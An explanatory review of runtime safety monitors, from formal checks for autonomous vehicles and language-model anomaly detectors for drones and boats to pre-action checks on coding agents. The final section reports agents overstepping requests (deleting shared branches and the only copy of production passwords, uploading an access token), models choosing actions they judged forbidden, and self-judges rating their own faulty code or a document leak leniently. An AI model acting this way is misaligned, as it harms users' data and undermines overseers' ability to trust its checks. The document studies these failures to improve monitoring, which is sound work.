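The example shows how the reasoning works, but it is weak evidence that the method would have prevented the crash. CARLA could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data by hand, and she made the vision labels fluctuate as they had in the report. She also analysed the log after the simulated run, so the monitor never had to steer the car in time. In the real crash, the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, but Uber had disabled emergency braking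 under computer control, so the software could not act on that conclusion.

The threat rule also has a serious gap. As written, it applies only to things that are moving, so it does not cover a person standing still in the road.

For a larger test, Gilpin used 18,538 labelled objects from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. She corrupted half of the objects in each frame by either swapping the label or changing the size by up to two standard deviations. The table shows the results as shares of all objects, averaged over ten runs.

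| Method | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every subsystem error | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Use the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority reduced both kinds of error. The last row implies false alarms on 9.6% of the uncorrupted objects and correct alarms on 96.6% of the corrupted ones. However, half of the objects in the test were corrupted, and real perception systems don't get half of their objects wrong. If the same rates held when only 1% of objects were wrong, 10,000 objects would produce about 97 correct alarms and 950 false ones.

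### Rules backed by a proof

Gilpin's driving rules are sensible, but nobody has proved that a car which obeys them will stay safe. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that starts with such a proof. Their running example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and sets the flow f into the tank, with negative values for draining. The controller must choose a flow in this range:

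−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

Before the system runs, engineers prove that the water level always stays within its limits if the controller makes only permitted choices. The level can't exceed the upper limit m because at most ε seconds pass before the next decision, and in that time a permitted choice can raise the current level x by at most m − x. The model also assumes that an empty tank can't lose more water. Unlike a test, the proof covers every starting level and every permitted choice.

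But the proof covers only a model of the tank, and a real tank might leak or collect rain. So while the system runs, a monitor checks that the chosen flow is in the permitted range and that the next measured level is consistent with the model. ModelPlex derives these checks from the model and proves that the safety proof applies to any system that passes them. The controller can be an unverified program, such as a neural network.

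Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.8 and ε is half a second. The highest permitted flow is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 litres per second, so the monitor blocks a proposed flow of 0.8. If the controller chooses 0.3, the level should be 9.95 half a second later. If the sensor reads 9.99, water is coming from somewhere else. The proof no longer applies, so a fallback opens the drain even though the tank hasn't overflowed.

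If the controller had chosen the full 0.4, the same rain would have raised the level to 10.04 before the next check. Engineers can prevent this only if they know a limit on how far the world can differ from the model. If rain never adds more than 0.1 litres per second, they can lower the permitted flow by that amount. Mitsch and Platzer explain that without such a limit, the monitor still detects differences when it takes measurements, but the fallback is not guaranteed to keep the system safe.

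Proving a rule also exposes assumptions that people overlook. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) considers the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. This seems obvious but is false if someone throws the ball upwards, so Platzer's valid version requires the ball to start at rest.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies ModelPlex to driving, using it with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

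A ModelPlex monitor for the Uber car would have needed only the object's position and how it might move, not whether it was a vehicle or a bicycle. But the monitor can't detect a danger that its model leaves out. If the drone's model contains only height, speed and battery charge, the drone can pass every check while descending onto a burning roof.

### Joining rules to learned perception

A rule about fire or pedestrians needs a component that recognises them, usually a neural network. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that writing formal specifications for systems that work with learned representations is still an open problem, because simple measurements of their state are often unavailable. The paper builds conditions directly from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input, and combines them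 into rules about time, such as that a robot must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. This avoids translating the scene into words, but the rule can only be as reliable as the embedding's information about whether the gripper is holding something.

Other researchers still use symbolic representations. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (2025) describes a system in which a neural network turns an image into a scene graph, a set of statements such as "pedestrian, on, road". A checker compares the graph with common-sense knowledge and rejects or corrects it if it is unrealistic. The design resembles Gilpin's, but it uses a learned model of common-sense relations instead of searching ConceptNet directly.

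*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the behaviour of other drivers as evidence. If a group of cars is crossing the intersection ahead, the car's own light is probably red. If several cars change lanes at the same place and no intersection explains it, there is probably an obstacle. When these rules and the vision system give conflicting results for a traffic light, the car uses the result from the rules.

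In eight simulated recordings, the rules raised the accuracy of red-light detection by 5 to 56 percentage points. But the vision system was a weak baseline, with an accuracy below 50% in five of the recordings. The published precision and recall imply that the light was red in about 78% of frames in one recording, so a program that always answered "red" would have beaten the combined system's 67% accuracy. Such a program would also have beaten the combined system in two other recordings.

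The rules were right on about 70% to 95% of the frames where they applied. They always override the vision system on those frames, so they help only if the vision system is less accurate than they are, and they could make a good vision system's results worse.

The combined system was 100% accurate on stopped vehicles blocking the road. But every frame contained an obstruction, and a group lane change always signaled it, so a system that always raised an alarm would have been just as accurate.

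In a more realistic test, the road contained animals that were absent from the vision system's training data. To save computation, the rules ran only when an uncertainty score was high. The vision system alone detected none of the animals, while the combined system detected them in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in another, without false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty score, which did not always activate the rules. Rules that depend on such a score share the weaknesses of the detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier.

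These rules also rely on how other drivers behave, so they can't be applied on an empty road. An earlier account of the project, *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025), measures accuracy only on frames that meet the rules' conditions.

### What does "reasonable" mean?

Gilpin's monitors classify an action or description as reasonable if it obeys a set of common-sense rules. The output is yes or no, although she thinks it should be a score. She also does not treat every broken rule as a failure. Her thesis mentions a driver who glides through a stop sign when nobody is around, which she would record but not classify as a failure because it had no consequences.

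Rane (2024), in *Position: The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI researchers should adopt the standard American courts often use to judge people, which is what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. She contrasts a rule, such as "Driving in excess of 25 miles per hour is not allowed", which applies in any weather, with a standard, such as a ban on excessive speed in bad weather, which requires someone to judge what is excessive. Nobody can list every reasonable action in advance, so the law relies on judgement for cases that no rule covers.

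The reasonable person differs from the average person. Rane notes that an average driver may sometimes text at the wheel, but a reasonable one would not. A monitor that learns what is normal from recorded behaviour could therefore learn to accept bad habits. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) similarly distinguishes describing normal behaviour from prescribing intended behaviour. A system that recommends treatments may have learned from several hospitals' data but still need to follow the protocols of the hospital where it is used. People have to supply the intended behaviour, and Onnes leaves open how best to represent it.

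In negligence cases, courts ask whether the defendant neglected a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken and that would have prevented the harm. The duty of care extends to other people in general. Gilpin's priorities, by contrast, are the passenger's safety, sense of safety, and comfort, as well as efficiency. Under them, a pedestrian matters only as a threat to the car, so a system could follow all of these priorities and still fail the legal test.

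The legal standard would handle the drone's cases well. Even without a rule about either, a reasonable operator would fly past the inflatable octopus and refuse to land on the burning roof. But the standard doesn't define anything a program can calculate. Judges and juries rely on a lifetime of experience and usually decide after the harm, while a monitor has to decide before the drone lands. Rane proposes the standard as a research goal and says nobody will know whether current models can meet it until researchers test them for it. Language models are one possible source of the missing common sense, since they have learned from a vast amount of human writing.

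## Can language models judge unusual scenes in time?

A language model's judgment of a scene is useful only if it comes before the vehicle has to act. The first researchers to use these models to monitor robots mainly tested whether the judgments were correct. Later researchers had to work the models' slow answers into the control of a moving robot.

### Asking what could mislead the car

Elhafsi and colleagues designed their monitor to detect semantic anomalies, such as a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of phrases describing each object and its location. A program puts the list into a prompt for a language model, text-davinci-003. The model generates answers to four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and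 whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then labels the whole scene normal or anomalous. The prompt includes a worked example about a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which the car might mistake for a green light.

The researchers tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator, in scenes that included traffic lights on trucks, stop signs on billboards, and an elephant in the next lane. The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies. It also raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations, and on 46% of those from drives past ordinary traffic lights. At two observations a second, the 22% rate means a false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average.

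The 92% figure is generous because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, whereas each ordinary observation counted separately. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would catch 1 − 0.78¹⁰ = 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten observations. But chance can't explain the whole result, because Mahalanobis distance, counted the same way, caught only 48% of the anomalies with a false alarm rate of 21%.

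Many of the errors began in the object detector that supplied the language model's input. It sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture of one on a billboard, even though there was no billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

The language model made mistakes of its own. It flagged a building beside the road because it might block the car's view, and it accepted a stop sign on a billboard because a car should be able to obey stop signs. In both cases, listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict.

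The monitor did not replace the detectors described earlier. When the car's object detector made a mistake, the language model raised an alarm only 9% of the time, compared with 42% when the detector was right. SCOD, a method that estimates the detector's uncertainty, caught 80% of the mistakes at a similar false alarm rate. The language model had no access to the detector's internal values, and the detector can be wrong in a scene that sounds normal.

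A second experiment shows that a sensible judgement about a scene can be a poor predictor of failure. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. Some of these objects, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks, resembled the blocks or bowls. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects, so it mostly agreed with people about what might confuse a robot.

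However, the monitor's alarms did not predict when the arm would fail. In the 250 runs with a lookalike, it raised an alarm in 83% of the failed runs and 90% of the successful ones. The arm failed in about 30% of runs even with nothing extra on the table, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty spot, and common sense about objects does little to predict such failures.

### A fast check and a slow judge

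Querying a large model about every observation takes too long for a fast-moving vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that queries the model only when a faster check finds something unusual.

The fast check compares the current scene with a store of normal experience. Before deployment, engineers collect descriptions of scenes in which the robot worked safely. A small language model turns each description into an embedding, a vector e_i that places descriptions with similar meanings close together. During operation, the system computes the embedding e of the current scene and scores it by its similarity to the closest stored scene:

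s(e) = − max_i (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The minus sign makes unusual scenes score higher. This is the nearest-neighbour detector from earlier, applied to descriptions of scenes rather than image features. In most tests, the researchers used the five closest scenes instead of only the closest one.

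Engineers set the threshold by scoring each stored scene against only the others, since it would match itself perfectly and score −1. The threshold τ is the smallest value with at least a chosen share of these scores, such as 95%, at or below it. If τ is −0.90 and a rooftop on fire has a similarity of 0.84 to its closest match, its score is −0.84, which is above the threshold, so the system raises an alarm.

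Sinha and colleagues first tested this check on written descriptions of what an air taxi might see. MPNet, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, correctly classified 93% of scenes as normal or anomalous. GPT-4 classified 75% correctly when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned step by step. But the comparison favoured MPNet, which had a store covering nearly all the normal objects in the test, and GPT-4 did not. The check did worse when the store covered fewer of those objects. Some anomalies resemble ordinary descriptions, as a swarming flock of birds resembles "flying bird".

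The stored experience also has to match the places where the robot will operate. In CARLA, CLIP, a model that can compute embeddings directly from images, raised false alarms on 5% of normal images when the store included the test routes and 57% when it didn't. When Mistral, a language model with about seven billion parameters, computed embeddings from text descriptions instead, the rate rose only from 5% to 19%. However, those descriptions had been corrected. When they came from the object detector's raw output, accuracy was about 70% at best.

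After an alarm, a larger language model receives the scene description and a list of recovery options, such as landing in a field. It must choose an option or decide the anomaly is harmless, as it should for the inflatable octopus.

Sinha and colleagues tested this stage on the air-taxi descriptions. They timed the models separately, querying them over the internet from a drone's onboard computer. The results below are from 2024, and much newer models exist.

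| Model | Hazardous anomalies caught | Harmless anomalies flagged | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 82% | 28% | 3.10 s |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 89% | 10% | 18.88 s |

In the test, models decided only whether the aircraft should continue or fall back, so even the 89% figure does not measure how often a model would pick the right place to land.

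### Keeping several escape routes open

A vehicle can lose options while it waits for a language model's answer. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. There are lay-bys 50 and 200 metres ahead. An unusual object triggers an alarm, and the model takes 1.5 seconds to choose between the lay-bys. If the car keeps its speed during that time, it travels 30 metres and can no longer stop at the first one.

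If the car carries on at full speed, it covers 30 metres before the answer arrives and needs another 40 to stop, so it can no longer use the first lay-by. If it brakes at once, it covers 24.4 metres in the same time and slows to 12.5 metres per second. It could then stop within another 15.6 metres, so it could still use either lay-by.

AESOP's planner looks for movements of this kind automatically. It uses model predictive control, which plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step, it computes an ordinary trajectory towards the goal and a recovery trajectory for each option it is keeping open. If u_t^i is the control command on trajectory i at time t, with i = 0 for the ordinary trajectory, the plans must meet three conditions:

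- Each recovery trajectory i ends in its own recovery region within T steps.
- All recovery trajectories use the same commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time that the language model may take.
- The first command of the ordinary trajectory is also the first command of every recovery trajectory: u_t^0 = u_t^i.

The second condition makes the recovery plans branch only after the language model's answer is due. The third ensures that the recovery plans are still available after the robot takes one more ordinary step. When the fast check raises an alarm, the robot follows the part that the recovery plans share, which usually means slowing down. If the language model finds no danger, the robot returns to its task.

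Sinha and colleagues tested the AESOP planner on 500 simulated drone flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. AESOP reached the recovery region chosen by the language model in all 500. A planner that kept recovery trajectories available but did not account for the wait for the language model's answer succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a recovery only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

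They also flew a real drone that was supposed to land on a red box. It diverted to a blue box when another drone was on the red one, and to a holding area when both boxes were occupied. When there was an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down until the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, then landed normally.

### What the guarantee covers

A theorem supports the 100% result. If the planner can find a valid plan at the start, the robot always stays within its physical limits and has at least one recovery option. If the language model chooses an option after an alarm, the robot reaches the corresponding recovery region within T + 1 steps and stays there.

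The proof extends each plan one step at a time. If a valid recovery trajectory exists now, then after the robot carries out the first command, the rest is still valid but one step too short. Engineers choose each recovery region so that the robot can always stay inside it, as a landed drone can stay on the ground. Adding one command that keeps the robot in the region completes the new plan. After an alarm, the planner shortens both T and K by one at each step, so the rest of the old plan is long enough. The recovery trajectories do not separate until K steps after the alarm, so if the answer arrives by then, every option that was open at the alarm is still open.

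The theorem depends on the answer arriving within K. In the simulation, Sinha and colleagues set K to 1.5 seconds, based on another study's timings of GPT-4 with a different style of prompt. In their own hardware timings, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning averaged 18.88 seconds. One of the simulated drones flew at about 2.5 metres per second, so it would travel about 47 metres in that time. The car in the example would have to average less than 2.7 metres per second, almost stopping in its lane, to keep the first lay-by available that long.

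For the real drone, the researchers used the faster GPT-3.5 Turbo. They timed 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds because about 95% of the answers arrived within that time. Every answer in the test flights arrived in time, but the measured distribution suggests that about one in 20 would be late. The theorem doesn't cover late answers, and Sinha and colleagues left what to do after a timeout for later work. The real drone's model was also less accurate than the best one in the table, and its time limit was longer than the 1.5 seconds used in the simulation.

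The theorem also assumes that the planner's model of the robot's motion is accurate. This model left out the extra lift a drone gets near a surface, so the real drone jumped slightly before settling on the blue box. The jump was harmless, but a gust of wind that the model doesn't account for might be dangerous near a wall.

The theorem also does not show that the language model's choice is right. If the model chooses a car park full of people, AESOP will reliably fly the drone there, and this will count as a success in the 100% figure, which measures only whether the drone reached the chosen region. The theorem guarantees only that at least one recovery option stays open. Several usually stayed open in the experiments, but if only one does, the language model has no real choice of where to go.

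### How the errors multiply

A hazard leads to a correct response only if every stage works. Suppose the fast check notices 90% of hazardous anomalies and the language model recognises 89% of those it receives. Together they catch

0.90 × 0.89 = 0.80

or about 80%. This assumes that the 89% rate also holds for the anomalies that pass the first stage. If it was instead measured on all hazardous anomalies, the combined rate could be anywhere from 79%, when the two stages miss different hazards, to 89%, when the fast check misses only hazards that the language model would have misjudged anyway.

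The setup on the real drone gives a lower estimate. Sinha and colleagues set its fast check to catch at least 90% of the anomalies in a calibration set. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 82% of hazards in the text-only test, and about 95% of its answers met the time limit. If every late answer counts as a failure, multiplying these three rates gives about 70%. This estimate is rough because the rates come from different tests, and it doesn't account for hazards that the object detector never reports.

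Using two stages also reduces false alarms. If the fast check flags 5% of ordinary scenes and the language model wrongly orders a recovery for 10% of those, the robot abandons its task in only 0.5% of ordinary scenes. It still slows down in all 5% while it waits for the language model. A designer can therefore make the fast check more sensitive to catch more hazards, but the robot will spend more time waiting.

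### Asking before anything goes wrong

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by such models, warns that diagnosing a problem can take so long that it causes the collision it was meant to prevent. One way to reduce this delay is to use a large model less often. *RC-NF* (2026) describes a small learned detector that checks whether the movements of a robot and the objects around it look normal, and raises an alarm within 100 milliseconds on a real robot. In *FrankenBot* (2025), short programs check for predictable problems, such as an object that has moved. A small language model handles problems the programs miss, and a large vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, makes a new plan only when the small model fails.

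Another solution is to query the large models before there is an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, called FORTRESS. While a drone is flying normally, a vision-language model takes about six seconds to mark possible landing places in the drone's camera image. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list general kinds of danger, such as high temperature or being too close to people. The system stores both results for later.

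FORTRESS then turns each danger into a quick test. It embeds the danger's name and descriptions of scenes known to be safe, then measures the distance between the danger and each description as one minus their cosine similarity. It sets a threshold distance that nearly all the safe descriptions exceed. If the description of something near the drone's path is closer to the danger than this threshold, the planner avoids the area around it. For example, "person" and "ladder" may both be safe, while "person on a ladder" is too close to "worker injury".

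On the drone's hardware, the safety test took 0.011 seconds and planning a path took 1.28 seconds. Both happen after the alarm, so the drone doesn't have to wait for a large model during the most urgent part of the response. FORTRESS is well suited to the case of the drone that can land perfectly on a burning roof, provided that the object detector reports the fire and the list of dangers includes heat.

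Ganai and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, collected in a room under construction. They compared it with models that judged each description when queried.

| Method | Hazards caught | Safe descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 2% |
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 13% |
| FORTRESS, OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 18% |
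| GPT-4o | 89% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 95% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 30% |

The best version of FORTRESS had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.90, compared with 0.87 for o3-mini. But it missed 18% of the hazards, while o3-mini missed 5% and o4-mini none, so it would be a poor choice where misses are far worse than false alarms. The choice of embedding model also made a large difference. Voyage AI's embeddings did best on invented descriptions of scenes around a boat but much worse on the real robot, so an engineer could not have used the boat results to pick the best embedding model for the robot.

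In simulation, FORTRESS produced safe and successful recovery plans more often than planning based on AESOP, which did not avoid dangerous areas on the way to its recovery region. FORTRESS needs a separate monitor to signal a problem. It also treats each danger as a stationary circle, so it is better suited to hazards like a chemical spill than to moving ones like a passing fire engine.

### A vision-language model at sea

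*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapted AESOP's two stages to a small uncrewed boat and used newer models, including GPT-5. The vision-language model receives the camera image itself, so it does not depend on an object detector's description. A separate program draws numbered paths over the open water in the image, and the model chooses one or keeps the boat where it is. The boat follows that choice until a human operator on shore takes control.

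The researchers prepared 40 harbour scenes, ten each showing fires, people in the water, warning signs and the flags that mark divers below. They scored each model's written answer from 0 to 1. Recognising the hazard was worth half the score, and explaining why it mattered and proposing a sensible action were worth a quarter each. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in an average of 5.7 seconds. GPT-5 scored 0.87 after 30 seconds at a medium reasoning setting, and did no better at a high setting, which took 59 seconds. With only 40 scenes, the gap between 0.83 and 0.87 is well within the margin of error.

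So on these scenes a faster model was only slightly less accurate, unlike in AESOP's tests, where GPT-4 took nearly 19 seconds to reach its best result. The scores deserve some caution because GPT-5 itself marked each answer by comparing it with one written by a person. GPT-5 was not told which company's model had produced the answer, but it may still have favoured the style of related models, and OpenAI's models did score highest.

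The models still had trouble recognising small details. Across all the models tested, 64% of the answers about diver flags and 30% of those about people in the water fell in the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 1% of those about fires. The models often missed the flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy. In some of these answers, they still advised the boat to slow down and keep clear, which sounds sensible even when the model has not detected the divers.

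Christensen and colleagues also tested whether the model chooses a good action, which AESOP's theorem leaves open. At least 11 people marked the paths they found acceptable in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them agreed. The best model, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes, taking about 16 seconds. Always staying put was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to the right in 50%. The 95% confidence intervals for the model (52 to 80%) and for staying put (31 to 60%) overlap. The researchers also picked the best model using the same 40 scenes, which probably inflated its score a little.

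Choosing a path was harder for the models than describing the danger. In the ten fire scenes, a simulated boat that followed GPT-5's choices was on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire after ten seconds and 3.5 metres further away after a minute. Holding its position would have been slightly better for the first ten seconds.

The researchers then ran the system five times on a real boat near a diver flag, using GPT-5 at the medium setting. In the run they describe in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. The system took about 30 seconds to respond. A person raised each alarm by hand, so these runs did not test whether the fast check would have noticed the flag.

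A delay of 30 seconds is easier to accept on a slow boat. At the one knot assumed in the fire simulation, the boat travels 15 metres in that time, while a drone at 2.5 metres per second would travel 75 metres. Handing control to a person also takes time. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on automated inland vessels suggesting that people can need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple situations.

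## How do software agents check actions before taking them?

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, edit files and use online services. It can usually wait half a minute before deleting a file, whereas a drone or a boat could hit something in that time. But harmful actions rarely look unusual. Developers delete files and restart servers every day, so the same command can be routine or disastrous depending on what the user asked for.

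### Ordinary commands that nobody asked for

The AI company Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one case, adapted from the log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project and can exist on a developer's machine, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Other logged cases include an agent uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and an agent trying to change the structure of a live database.

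A detector trained on developers' commands would flag none of these as unfamiliar, because only the combination of command, target and request is new, as in the semantic anomalies described earlier. The drone's camera can at least show the burning roof, but the limits of a user's permission may not be written down anywhere.

Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a definition that a program can check. If A is the set of actions that a request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, an action a is overeager when:

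a ∉ A, and a either changes something or reads something sensitive

To apply this, the researchers had to write down the limits of A for every test scenario, which users rarely do. In one scenario, a folder contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. If casually asked to tidy up, a careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files. It would still have passed a test that checked only whether the junk was gone.

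Qu and colleagues ran four coding agents on 500 scenarios, without any automatic approval check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks. The two programs differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

Telling the agent what it was allowed to do also helped. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 15.8% of runs without such a statement and 3.9% with one. With another model, GLM-4.6, the statement cut the rate from 17.1% to zero. But when the researchers also varied the wording, files and other features of the scenarios, the reduction for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

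*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in about one in five harmless tasks across several agents and models. Both studies used scenarios designed to elicit this behaviour, so neither figure shows how often it occurs in everyday work.

### What fixed permissions can block

The simplest check is a list of commands or files that the agent may not use. A program enforces the list, so nothing the agent writes can change the outcome. A rule against deleting anything on the shared server would have saved the branches, though it would also block deletions that a user wanted.

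Many sensible rules don't fit into such a list. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in plain language for Claude Code. Whether an action breaks "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and a rule that lets one part of a system read data but never write it depends on what a command means. The paper's automated count suggested that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but a comparison with human labels showed that this was too high.

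Users also loosen permissions to avoid interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, for example, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

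### When the acting model checks itself

An agent can also judge its own next action without a second model. Most models have the knowledge to do this but often fail to use it.

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 records of simulated tasks in which an agent had done something risky, and used each record in three tests. In the first, a model read a general description of the events and said whether the action was risky. In the second, it read the full record and answered the same question. In the third, it took over just before the risky step and chose the next action.

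The table shows four of the models. The last two columns show results from repeating the third test, first with safety instructions and then with a separate check of each proposed action.

| Model | Recognised risk in description | Recognised risk in record | Acted safely | Acted safely with instructions | Acted safely with separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
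| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The separate check used the same model as the agent, so the improvement came from assessing risk in a separate step rather than from a better judge. The check turned the events into a short general description, assessed whether the proposed action was risky, and sent any criticism back to the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score was only slightly lower with the check (1.45 out of 3) than with safety instructions alone (1.52).

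These models are now old. Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which some agent had already failed, so the third test doesn't measure how often agents act dangerously in general. Every record contained a risk, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The study therefore doesn't measure how well the models tell risky actions from safe ones.

*Says Block, Still Acts* investigates why a model might recognise a forbidden action and still choose it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open-weight models workplace scenarios in which a policy forbade an action that was technically possible. In one version of each scenario, the model judged the action. In the other, it chose among several possible actions. The researchers measured its leaning in each version:

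m_J = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

m_A = ℓ(a) − log Σ_b exp ℓ(b)

Here a is the forbidden action, b ranges over the alternatives, and ℓ is the log-probability the model assigns to an action, adjusted for the length of the action's text. A negative m_J means the model leans towards BLOCK, and a higher m_A means a stronger preference for the forbidden action. In some scenarios, a model answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden action.

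One possible explanation is that the model loses information about the danger when it moves from judging an action to choosing one. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations during judgement to predict whether an action was safe. They then applied it, unchanged, to the activations during the choice of action. Its best AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the model, which means the activations still contained much of the information about safety.

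The researchers then altered the internal values directly. A change that pushed the verdict strongly towards BLOCK barely affected which action the models chose. At the standard strength, it had between 1.0% and 3.6% of the effect of a change designed to steer the action itself. The models seem to use partly separate mechanisms to judge actions and to choose them, so training a model to recognise danger better may not make it act more safely.

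This evidence comes from models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, and it concerns preferences among listed options, not actions in a long task. In one of the three models, switching the written verdict between ALLOW and BLOCK did strongly change the later choice. A designer doesn't have to rely on the model to follow its own verdict, because an ordinary program can detect the word BLOCK and stop the command.

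Enforcing the verdict is only useful if it is sound, and models tend to rate their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action in different positions in a conversation. In one format, the user presented the action for rating in a fresh conversation. In the others, the action appeared as something the model had just written, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one.

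Tests could establish which pieces of code worked. Ratings in a fresh conversation separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own code in its next reply, and to 0.89 in the same reply, mainly because it rated faulty code higher. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document.

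The effect depended on the code appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently help. The effect was much weaker for code written by another model, for which the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in every format. A developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will work on the agent's own actions.

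Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long sessions is uncertain. Moving the record and the proposed action into a fresh conversation is easy and avoids most of the problem, even if the same model judges the action.

### Do the judge and the agent make the same mistakes?

A fresh conversation doesn't remove errors that come from the model's training. If the agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy because of its name, a judge with similar training may do the same.

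Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, and tests on unrelated examples show that the judge misses 10% of harmful actions. If the judge's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, an average of one harmful action gets through per 1,000 tasks. If the judge instead shares the misunderstanding behind five of the ten actions, it approves all five and misses 10% of the others, so an average of 5.5 get through.

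Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. But the rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models.

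When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different kind of model as the judge may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of a specialised scoring model's confident errors.

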